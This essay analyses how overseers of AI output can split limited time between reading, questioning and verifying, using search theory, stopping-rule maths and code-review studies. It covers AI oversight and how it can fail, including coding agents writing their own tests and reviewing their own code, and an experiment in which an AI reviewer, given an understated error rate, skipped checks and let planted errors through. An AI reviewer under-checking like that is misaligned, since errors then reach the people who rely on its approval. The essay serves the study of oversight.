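# How overseers should spend limited time between reading, questioning and verifying

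## What does an overseer divide when time is short?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which people assigned by an organisation monitor the system's operation and output and intervene to reduce risk. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that a requirement like this assumes reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is.

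The person who must judge a piece of work (the overseer) usually has a fixed amount of time, or budget, for that piece or for a batch. The overseer can divide this time among reading, questioning and verifying, and more time on one leaves less for the other two. Reading means inspecting the output itself, without outside evidence. Questioning means asking the AI system that produced the output (the assistant), or another model, about it. Verifying means testing a claim against evidence the assistant did not produce, such as a source, a calculation or a test run.

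### Reading, questioning and verifying

Reading, questioning and verifying are all part of ordinary programming work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company, about how they oversee coding agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks with tools. The developers read the changed code file by file, ask the agent why it proposes two classes where one might do, and run tests.

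Reading takes longer when the output is longer or less familiar to the reader. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent a good while working out code the agent had written. Reading also has to be repeated. After asking for a fix, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. A reader can catch problems that are visible in the text: contradictions, gaps, departures from the request, and claims the reader already knows to be false. They will probably miss a false claim that is plausible and fits its surroundings, and they will miss more when they are tired.

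Reading may reveal more than people expect. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The 72% is an optimistic bound on how often an overseer could catch the error by reading, because the model read every step of runs already known to have failed. An overseer doesn't know whether a run has failed and often sees only the final result.

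Questioning is cheap by the minute. It can bring out an assumption the assistant never stated, an instruction it misread, or a mismatch between its explanation and its output. The trouble is where the evidence comes from. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put the agent's account of its own reasons as wrong about 10% of the time, and said that it sounds very confident even then. Asking a different model helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Many organisations do not go even that far: Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.)

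Verifying takes the most time per claim and depends least on the assistant. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its effort to find security flaws in important software with Claude models, describes what it takes to confirm one reported flaw. A reviewer reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes a detailed report for the software's maintainers. This work exposes errors that look sound on the page, but only in the claim being tested.

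Checks also vary in how independent they are of the agent. Some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct, even though the agent sometimes writes the tests. Running the agent's own tests is closer to questioning than to verifying, because if the agent misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass.

### Forty claims and an hour

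Suppose an assistant has written a report that makes 40 factual claims. Two of them are false, and the overseer does not know which. The overseer has 60 minutes. Reading the whole report takes 20 minutes, and verifying one claim takes 5.

Verifying everything would take 200 minutes, so the overseer will have to leave most of the claims unverified. Questioning also takes time from the same hour, and how much depends on what the overseer asks. The best split depends on several things these figures don't show, including how likely a reader is to notice a false claim, whether the assistant's answers would point to the right place, and how much harm a false claim does if it goes undetected.

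### One output or many

The overseer with the 40-claim report is deciding how to divide time within one report. An overseer who receives fifty such reports a week must first decide how much time to give each one, and whether to skip any.

Naito gives a compact way to see how the two connect. Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the time one review takes at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available. Review of any substance is possible only if

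*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

When outputs need more review time than the overseer has, the overseer either leaves some unreviewed or reviews each less thoroughly. Both lower *d*, the probability that the overseer detects an error that is present. If *V* outputs arrive in each period and a share *p* of them contain an error, then *Vp*(1 − *d*) errors get through and the overseer sees only the other *Vpd*.

The number of errors an overseer catches can hide a rise in the number missed. In an invented example, 10 of 100 outputs contain an error and the overseer detects each error with probability 0.8, so on average the overseer catches 8 and misses 2. If the volume doubles while reviewer time stays the same, and the detection probability falls to 0.5, the overseer catches 10 errors, only 2 more than before, but misses 10, five times as many.

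Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, so it isn't a basis for forecasts. Some evidence from patent offices supports it. When promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

The overseer also makes the two decisions with different information. Within a report, what the overseer finds on page two can guide what to verify next. Across a batch, the overseer often has to choose before opening anything, based on the kind of work and the consequences of an error. Dividing time well within a report doesn't make up for choosing one that didn't need the attention. Meta, for example, scores each proposed code change for its risk of causing a production incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated checks can approve some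 low-risk changes on their own, while human reviewers get the riskier ones.

### What a wrong verdict costs

An overseer can miss an error by accepting it, or raise a false alarm by rejecting or sending back sound work. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, but an overseer who becomes more suspicious with the same evidence will miss fewer errors and raise more false alarms.

How suspicious to be depends on the two costs. Say a miss costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and the overseer believes the output contains an error with probability *q*. Accepting then costs *qM* on average and rejecting costs (1 − *q*)*F*, so rejecting is the cheaper choice when

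*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work are equally harmful, the overseer should reject only work that is more likely wrong than right. If accepting wrong work is nine times as harmful, the overseer should reject work that has even a 10% chance of being wrong.

Different errors seldom do equal harm. When an AI system watches for people on a railway line, a false alarm may cause needless braking and a delay, as *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes, while a miss can kill someone. But false alarms can also do harm beyond the immediate delay. The same paper cites earlier studies in which they often hurt people's performance and trust in automation more than misses did, though most of those studies used difficult detection tasks. For software, Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) bases the amount of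 review largely on a change's "blast radius", meaning what happens when it breaks. A payment system therefore needs much closer review than a prototype with no users.

It also matters who is harmed by an overseer's error. In Anthropic's security work, the assistant's output is a report of a flaw. A reviewer who passes on a mistaken report has committed a miss, and volunteer maintainers lose time on it. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of low-quality AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that of five findings about curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, three were mistaken, one was a bug with no security consequence, and one was a real vulnerability. But a reviewer who grows stricter in response will eventually reject a correct report, and that false alarm leaves a vulnerability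 open to attackers.

### A verdict, a rate or a training signal

Overseers also need to learn different things in the time they have. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, where someone corrects or stops a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone follows a system's behaviour over many cases to redesign or retrain it. A radiologist checking an AI-written report on one patient needs a verdict on that report. A designer watching for a decline in the same system's performance needs its error rate, meaning the share of outputs with an error that matters, and can get it without reaching a verdict on most individual cases.

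A count from the security work shows how much those needs differ. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities from its Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. By the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that share includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will probably not fix. If the same rate held for the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed, about 1,800 of those would be mistaken. That estimate is useful to someone deciding whether the whole process is worth running, but nearly useless to a maintainer with one unreviewed report. It is also uncertain, because Anthropic gives priority to findings of high and critical severity, and the rate may differ for the rest.

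When the overseer's judgements are used to train the assistant, the developer cares about what the whole set teaches, and one wrong judgement among thousands may do little damage. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an online essay, raises the question of whether a few slow judgements would train a powerful model better than many quick ones. The answer depends on how much the model learns from each example. A verdict on a dangerous action has to arrive before the action, and continuous training suffers when judgements come late, but an estimate of the error rate can usually wait.

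### Oversight as a question of quantity

Code reviewers at Meta have come under time pressure. Adams and colleagues report that over one year the number of significant lines in each code change that a person submitted rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the second increase. If both figures describe roughly the same changes, the amount of code per developer about tripled. Over the same period, the share of changes that were reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

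People still appear to review much of the code that AI agents write. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked code changes by AI agents in public projects. The share merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the figure for human-written changes. They warn that such findings can reverse under equally defensible choices of method, such as whether to count the developer who set the agent to work as an independent reviewer. A logged review also doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on it.

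Overseers can hand the reviewing to models as well, but it is unclear whether this helps them keep up. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may be the most likely to try AI review, which would hide any benefit.

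Scalable oversight techniques let people assess an AI system's actions even when the system is very capable. The essay on scalable oversight focuses on cases where a person could eventually understand any one of the AI's actions, but there are so many that understanding them all would take too long. It treats this as more central than the case usually discussed, in which no human could understand the actions. With so many actions, whoever runs the system has to decide how much human time to spend on each, and that amount determines how subtle a problem can be before it is missed. A technique is therefore worth having if it helps people judge better in the same amount of time, even if it reveals nothing that a patient expert could not have found alone. Overseeing the work is also less demanding than doing it. A programmer reviewing a new feature must be able to tell how good this version is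 and whether it contains a vulnerability, but does not need to know the best way to write it.

All of this assumes that an overseer with enough time could settle the question. The essay concedes that some actions are so subtle that judging one would take more than the AI project's entire budget. For those actions, it makes no difference whether the overseer lacks the resources to judge or could not judge with any amount of them. The essay suggests that such cases are implausible for early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people, so the argument weakens as the gap in ability widens. A commenter adds the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning containing a flaw that nobody can find with a feasible amount of effort. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings.

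The disagreement is about how often an extra minute still improves the verdict. It does for the 40-claim report, because an overseer can settle a claim in five minutes with the right source. When no amount of checking would settle anything, dividing the hour better doesn't help. The overseer can then only refuse the work, limit what the assistant may do with it, or ask for it again in a form that someone can check.

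## How long is one answer worth checking?

An overseer who could find an error by checking still has to decide when to stop. The chance that another minute will turn up an error shrinks as the check goes on, because a long search that finds nothing suggests there is nothing to find. Eventually the average benefit of another minute is too small to justify the time. The mathematics for this decision comes largely from the US Navy's work on hunting submarines in the Second World War.

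### The detection curve

*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the field to Bernard Koopman and colleagues in the Navy's antisubmarine research group, who had many of its basic concepts by the spring of 1942. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* derives the central formula for a searcher whose path wanders at random over an area containing a target. If the whole path sweeps *C* times the size of the area and is divided into *n* short pieces, each piece has a chance *C*/*n* of passing over the target. The search fails only if every piece misses, which happens with probability (1 − *C*/*n*)ⁿ, or about exp(−*C*) for large *n*. A searcher who sweeps exactly the size of the area (*C* = 1) finds the target only 63% of the time, because the path crosses some ground twice and misses some.

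The same kind of curve describes a lookout's search. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treats glimpses as essentially independent trials, so each glimpse has the same chance of success however many have failed.

An overseer who looks steadily through a document, with no better idea where the error is, is in a similar position. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the formula for a worker checking an AI draft. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

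1 − exp(−*V*/*k*),

where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. (*V* is now a time, not a number of outputs.) If *k* is 5 minutes, the chance is 63% after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15. This is a detection curve: the chance of finding an error that is present, as a function of time spent looking.

### When another minute stops paying

Suppose the output contains at most one error that matters, and the probability that it contains one is *q*. If the overseer finds the error, repairing it takes *R* minutes. If the overseer misses it, someone later spends *c* minutes dealing with the consequences. We ignore false alarms for now.

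After *V* minutes without success, the output still contains an unfound error with probability *q* exp(−*V*/*k*). The overseer has a chance of about 1/*k* of finding such an error in the next minute, and finding it saves *c* − *R*. The next minute is therefore worth *q* exp(−*V*/*k*)(*c* − *R*)/*k*, and it costs one minute. The two balance when

*q* exp(−*V*/*k*) = *k*/(*c* − *R*).

Call the right-hand side *q*₀. If the error rate is below *q*₀ to begin with, even the first minute doesn't pay. If it is above, the best checking time is

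*V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*₀).

Koopman (1957) had already solved the general problem of distributing effort over many places, and Lijo's rule is the case with one place. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, works through Koopman's version with two regions, where a region gets no effort until the target is likely enough to be there. Work on stopping before the target is found came later. Iida (1984), in *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process*, credits the first such work to Chew and arrives at the same principle for several places, which is to stop when the expected reward from a little more effort drops below its cost.

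Lijo's example has *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so a missed error takes ten hours to undo. That gives *q*₀ = 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the rule to several error rates. The total time in the last two columns includes checking, repairs and the consequences of misses.

| Error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Chance of finding an error that is present | Misses per 1,000 outputs | Average total cost with best checking (minutes) | Average total cost with no checking (minutes) |
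|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 8.5 | 14.4 | 30.0 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 | 60.0 |
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 | 180.0 |

Whether to check an output hardly matters when the error rate is near the threshold. At a 1% error rate, checking for the best length of time saves about four seconds per output compared with not checking, while at 10% it saves more than 40 minutes.

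### A better assistant, the same misses

The number of misses is the same at every error rate from 1% to 30%, because the overseer keeps checking until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to *q*₀, which depends on *k*, *c* and *R*, not on how often the assistant errs. A worse assistant therefore gets a longer check. When the assistant improves, the overseer saves time but misses just as many errors. Misses fall only when the error rate drops below *q*₀, and by then the overseer has stopped checking and every error goes through.

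The time saved depends on the ratio of the old error rate to the new one. Each tenfold drop in the error rate saves *k* ln 10 minutes of checking, which is 11.5 minutes here. If the stakes are high enough that even a 0.1% error rate calls for a check, going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves as much time as going from 99% to 99.9%.

Making the checking itself quicker does reduce misses. If the assistant puts a source beside each claim and this cuts *k* from 5 minutes to 2.5, misses halve to 4.2 per 1,000. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At 1%, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because a check that was barely worth starting is now worth more time. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, similarly suggests that buyers worry less about a system's accuracy and ask the vendor whether it can detect its own errors and whether someone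 can trace its citations.

This assumes *k* stays fixed as the assistant improves, which may be optimistic. A better assistant could make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot. If the error rate halves from 10% to 5% while *k* doubles to 10 minutes, the best checking time falls only slightly, to 10.8 minutes, and missed errors double. Lijo lists the constant rate of misses as a prediction that still needs testing.

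### The cost of trusting too much

The rule needs an error rate, and the overseer may have the wrong one. Suppose the true rate is *q* and the overseer believes it is *m* times lower. They then check for *k* ln *m* fewer minutes than they should, and misses rise from *q*₀ to *mq*₀. Each extra miss costs *c* − *R* more than repairing the error would have. The extra misses therefore cost (*m* − 1)*q*₀(*c* − *R*) minutes, which simplifies to (*m* − 1)*k*. Subtracting the checking time saved leaves a net loss of

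*k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

An overseer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% lets through 85 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 8.5. They save about 12 minutes per output, mostly by checking less and partly by making fewer repairs, so timing only the overseer would show an improvement. With the missed errors included, the average total rises from 18.3 to 51.8 minutes per output.

The same formula covers an overseer who trusts the assistant too little, with *m* below 1. An overseer who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses 7 minutes per output, about a fifth of the loss from believing it is ten times lower. The loss is smaller because excess checking grows only with the logarithm of the mistake, while excess misses grow in proportion to it. The losses are much closer for smaller mistakes. An overseer who is wrong by a factor of two loses 1.5 minutes by trusting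 too much and 1.0 by trusting too little.

The loss from overtrust is also limited. The formula assumes that the overseer still checks a little, but an overseer who skips the check entirely loses only the value of the check, which is 2.5 minutes at a true error rate of 2%.

Lijo advises erring on the side of paranoia. That is right within the model, but the model leaves out false alarms, and the extra minutes spent checking one output may be taken from another that needed them more.

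Some evidence comes from people, but it is hard to interpret. Lijo reworks the results of an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. Overtrust could explain this pattern, but Lijo points out that the consultants could also have known the error rate and not much minded being wrong in an experiment.

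### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo used AI reviewers to control what the reviewer believes, and in October 2026 reported 540 sessions with Claude models. The reviewer, always Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a short brief giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The companies had filed these results after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer couldn't already know them. Each brief was either fully correct or contained one wrong figure that Lijo had planted, such as a figure from the wrong period, a figure from another company or a figure with two digits swapped.

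The reviewer could look up one line of one company's statement at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. On those figures, a full check takes 27 minutes and is better than no check when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

Lijo first fixed the number of lookups and counted how many planted errors the reviewer caught, using 25 defective drafts for each setting.

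| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught | Caught according to the fitted exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% |

The exponential curve fitted only modestly better than a straight line, and 25 drafts per setting are too few to show much about the exact shape. The first lookup did well because the reviewer had some idea where to look, and it landed on the wrong figure about twice as often as a random choice would have. Nine lookups caught every error, whereas an exponential curve would approach 100% without reaching it.

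Next, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. On average it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of 120 reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At a 2% error rate three in four reviews checked nothing, at 5% just over half checked everything, and from 10% upwards all of them did. The reviewer was comparing a full check with no check, and at 2% every review with at most one lookup wrote out that comparison. It would have done slightly better with a single lookup, by less than a minute per draft at 2% and by about four minutes at 5%.

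The overtrust test used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it checked in every case and no errors got through. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs. By the time values given in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The reviewer still corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, but it missed more errors because it checked less often.

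A warning made little difference. When Lijo repeated the test with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

It isn't surprising that a reviewer given the costs and the error rate in its prompt uses them to decide whether to check in full, and 3% is below the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, with planted errors that varied in difficulty. The reviewer caught 89% of the figures copied from another company, which leave a visible duplicate in the draft, and between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. The result still shows that a false error rate can make a reviewer ineffective even when it is able to find the errors. This matters for anyone who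 builds an automated review step and writes the assistant's track record into the prompt. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, who rarely have their costs written out for them and may react differently when errors are rare.

### Other detection curves

The exponential curve describes a search that depends a good deal on luck. At the other extreme, a perfectly systematic searcher never covers the same ground twice and never overlooks anything within range, so the chance of detection rises in a straight line to 100%. The U.S. Coast Guard quotes Koopman's view that all actual situations lie between the two, but adds that a systematic mistake can make a search worse than either. A reviewer makes this kind of mistake by rechecking every sum when the error is in the source.

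With a straight-line curve, every minute of checking is worth the same, so the best policy is to check everything or nothing. Lijo's reviewer, whose nine lookups covered every line, was nearly in this situation. A more accurate assistant can then lead to more missed errors. At the prices in the prompt, the reviewer should check everything when the error rate is 5%, and no errors get through. At 4%, the reviewer rightly skips the check, and 4% of drafts go out with an error. Lijo's test could not show this because none of its drafts at the 2% rate contained an error.

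For the report with 40 claims, two of them false, the expected time saved also rises in a straight line as the overseer verifies claims one by one. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so with Lijo's time figures, each five-minute verification saves 29.5 minutes on average. All 40 claims are worth verifying, so the overseer's hour runs out long before the stopping rule applies.

*What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) reviews experiments on people looking for targets in images. The plain exponential fits a trained observer looking for a bright spot on an empty background. In realistic scenes, a soldier with unlimited time often never finds the target, so the chance of success levels off below 100%. Search speed also varies widely, and in one experiment with 42 observers, the fastest searched at a rate 75% to 85% above the average. The curve for a group of mixed ability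 is a blend of several exponentials.

Reading seems likely to have a ceiling, because an overseer may not know that a plausible claim is false. A ceiling also changes the result about misses. Suppose the overseer can never recognise a fifth of the errors. At the best checking time, misses are then 0.85% plus a fifth of the error rate, or 2.85% when the assistant errs 10% of the time and 1.25% when it errs 2% of the time. A better assistant now leaves fewer missed errors, because it makes fewer of the errors that this overseer can't recognise.

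*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, assumes that the rate at which a verifier accepts invalid results falls as a power of the effort spent, which is eventually slower than an exponential fall. If doubling the effort halves that rate, the checking time that minimises the same kind of total cost is proportional to the square root of the assistant's error rate, and so is the number of errors missed. If an assistant made a hundredth as many errors, the checker would then need a tenth of the time and would miss a tenth as many.

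Some checks start slowly. An overseer might need twenty minutes to understand an argument before they could notice anything wrong with it. If they considered only the value of the first minute, they would give up at once, even if half an hour would be well spent. In the search literature, de Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) described the exponential curve as fairly realistic for many military uses but unsuitable for others, and worked out a more general solution. Iida's stopping results also extend to other curves, provided that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. A check that starts slowly doesn't meet that condition.

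The harm from overtrust is the main result that depends least on the shape of the detection curve. Lijo proves that for any detection curve, an overseer who underestimates the error rate checks no longer than they should and misses at least as many errors as they would with an accurate estimate. In simulations with a slow-starting curve and a long-tailed one, the logarithmic rule failed, but overtrust still made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other.

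### Several errors, unknown rates and very large losses

Real outputs often contain more than one error. If the overseer finds each one independently and each does the same harm, the expected number of errors replaces *q*. With Lijo's figures, a draft with two errors on average would be worth checking for about 27 minutes. But errors are often not independent. An assistant that misread one table has probably misread others, so finding an error is a reason to keep looking. And if a single surviving error ruins the whole output, finding one of two helps very little. In 1986, Richardson listed searches with multiple targets and false targets among the field's unsolved problems.

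An overseer who is sure there is at most one error can stop as soon as they find it. Planning an extra minute of checking then adds slightly less than a minute on average, because the overseer uses it only if they haven't yet found the error. Lijo calculates that misses are 0.60% when the assistant's error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more errors get through with a better assistant.

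The overseer usually doesn't know the error rate *q* either. For any fixed checking time, the average time lost rises linearly with *q*, so the overseer should use the average of the rates they consider possible. If they think 0.1% and 10% are equally likely, the average is about 5%, which calls for 8.9 minutes of checking. Using 1% instead, which is ten times the lower rate and a tenth of the higher one, would mean checking for less than a minute and losing about 12 minutes per output on average. Narrowing the range also takes work. By Lijo's calculation, the overseer would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile.

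Even a very large loss adds little to the best checking time. Raising the loss from a miss a hundredfold, from 600 minutes to 60,000, adds only 23 minutes, because under the exponential curve each extra 11.5 minutes cuts the remaining risk by a factor of ten. But under this rule, one loss of 60,000 minutes counts the same as a hundred losses of 600. A company that handles thousands of outputs may be able to average over such losses, but not over one that kills someone or destroys the company. In that case the overseer could choose the highest probability of a miss they are willing to accept, *r*, and check for *k* ln(*q*/*r*) minutes. Getting from a 1% error rate to one miss in 100,000 outputs would take about 35 minutes.

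This too depends on the curve continuing to rise. If the overseer can never recognise a fifth of the errors, and the assistant makes errors in 1% of its outputs, a 0.2% chance of a miss remains however long the check lasts. If a miss loses 60,000 minutes, the expected loss is 120 minutes per output. Checking for longer in the same way won't reduce that loss, though a different kind of check might.

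## Where do reviewers look, and when do they stop?

A detection curve does little to distinguish one minute of looking from another. Some experiments record where people look during that time, how long they look there, and when they give up. Most of this work uses images, and a smaller part uses code, which is closer to what an overseer reads.

### Longer looks at the same code

For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files while an eye tracker followed their gaze. In two of the files, a comment attributed one or two pieces of code to an AI tool called CodeForgeAI and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The tool did not exist, and people had written all of the code before October 2021. Each piece carried the label for some participants and not for others,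 so any difference in how they read labelled and unlabelled code came from what they believed about its origin.

An eye tracker records fixations, when the eye rests on one point and the reader takes in what is there, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. Khojah and colleagues counted pauses of more than 200 milliseconds as fixations. They used total fixation time to measure how long someone reviewed a piece of code, and saccade length to measure how thoroughly, because careful readers make shorter jumps than skimmers.

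Participants looked at AI-labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for very short pieces and grew with complexity. Six lines with nested conditions took about 15 seconds without the label, and the label added 5 seconds, or a third. On a 25-line piece it added 15 seconds, or 60%. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye jumps stayed the same length, at roughly 85 to 110 pixels, with or without the label. By this measure, they spent more time on the code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

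It is hard to say how much that matters, because the researchers didn't count the defects that participants found. They had put faults into every file to make the task realistic, but told participants that they would not assess performance. The extra time may have helped. An earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues, cited by Khojah and colleagues, found that people who fixated longer on faulty code also found more bugs, though people naturally keep looking at a bug once they have noticed it. Saccade length is also a limited measure of thoroughness, because it may not show that a reader stopped to work out a calculation in their head.

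They also cite a less encouraging result from Park and colleagues, who found that whether code was logically correct made no difference to how long people spent reviewing it. Readers apparently don't slow down for an error they haven't noticed, so the time they spend on a passage is a poor sign of whether it is sound.

Twelve of the 32 people also said they judged AI-labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Fourteen used the prompt. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between prompt and code to check that they matched. Others read it first to learn what the code was for. Comparing the two can expose code that works but does something nobody asked for. Reading the prompt as an explanation saves effort, but it may lead a reader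 to see what the code was meant to do instead of what it does.

Khojah and colleagues also describe a study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. Looking at the tests is a sensible use of time only if they are independent of the agent that wrote the patch.

Other labels have similar effects. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six patches to a Java charting library. Each patch was labelled as high or low priority and as the work of a senior or junior author. The priority label affected how long students took, and high-priority patches took more visual effort. Students also rated those patches as better, although the experiment controlled for quality. The label did not change their decisions to accept a patch. Labels seem to shift attention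 quite easily, but neither experiment shows that they improve verdicts. Many companies tell developers to be "extra careful" with AI-written code. Khojah and colleagues recommend that these companies spell out what a reviewer should do, but did not test any such procedure.

Most participants in the labelling experiment said they read from top to bottom and followed a function when the code called it. A file's position in the session made no clear difference to how long they looked at it. But the session had only four files of about 77 lines, with a ten-minute limit per file, so this is weak evidence of how long reviewers would look at the fortieth file in a large change.

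A reader who follows the page from top to bottom has particular trouble noticing omissions, because nothing on the page marks them. Some evidence comes from AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were cases where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so some systems may have caught more errors simply by objecting to more. To notice that something is missing, a reader needs some idea of what should be there. One way to get it is to write a checklist before opening the document, which also prevents the document from influencing the checklist.

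### After the first find

People who find one target tend to miss a second, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. The name suggests that people stop looking because they are satisfied with what they have found. Another explanation is that the first target keeps occupying their attention, leaving less for the rest of the search even if they continue.

The two explanations call for different habits. If people stop too soon, they need a reason to finish, such as having to sign off every section. If the first problem they find occupies their attention, they would do better to mark it, keep reading, and return to it at the end. Marking a problem and moving on takes so little effort that an overseer could adopt both habits without knowing which explanation is right.

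It is unclear how strong the effect is in text. It may be weaker than in images, because a document gives the reader a place to resume from, and finding one false claim may make a reader more suspicious of the others. It could also be stronger, because a reviewer who has found a serious fault can already send the work back and has little reason to finish reading if another version is coming. The assistant then repairs that one fault, and the reviewer may read the new version mainly to check the repair. If one misread table has produced several wrong figures and the reviewer caught only one, the rest can go unnoticed in both readings.

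### Errors that hardly ever appear

People also miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that made it widely known, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, and their targets are much rarer than those in most laboratory experiments. For example, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

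Detection can fall much further for the rarest targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, and reports a roughly logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players spotted it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players caught 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This matters for AI output because particular errors can be much rarer than the overall error rate suggests. An assistant might make a mistake in one report out of twenty but invent a court case in only one out of two thousand.

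When targets are rarer, people can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. On Wolfe's figures, 1,000 images at 50% prevalence contain 500 targets, of which people miss 35. At 1% they contain 10, of which people miss 3. Under the stopping rule, people should also search less when there is less to find. If 35 misses in 1,000 images was the right number for a searcher, then by that rule they would not have searched the rarer set at all, since it contains only 10 targets. The higher miss rate is a problem when each miss is so harmful that people should keep searching hard anyway, as with a bomb in a suitcase.

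In experiments reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looked at fewer objects when targets were rare, decided sooner that nothing was there, and became more reluctant to report a target, which reduced both hits and false alarms. Lijo's AI reviewer also checked less when its prompt understated the error rate, but it could compare the costs explicitly, while people seem to adjust without doing so.

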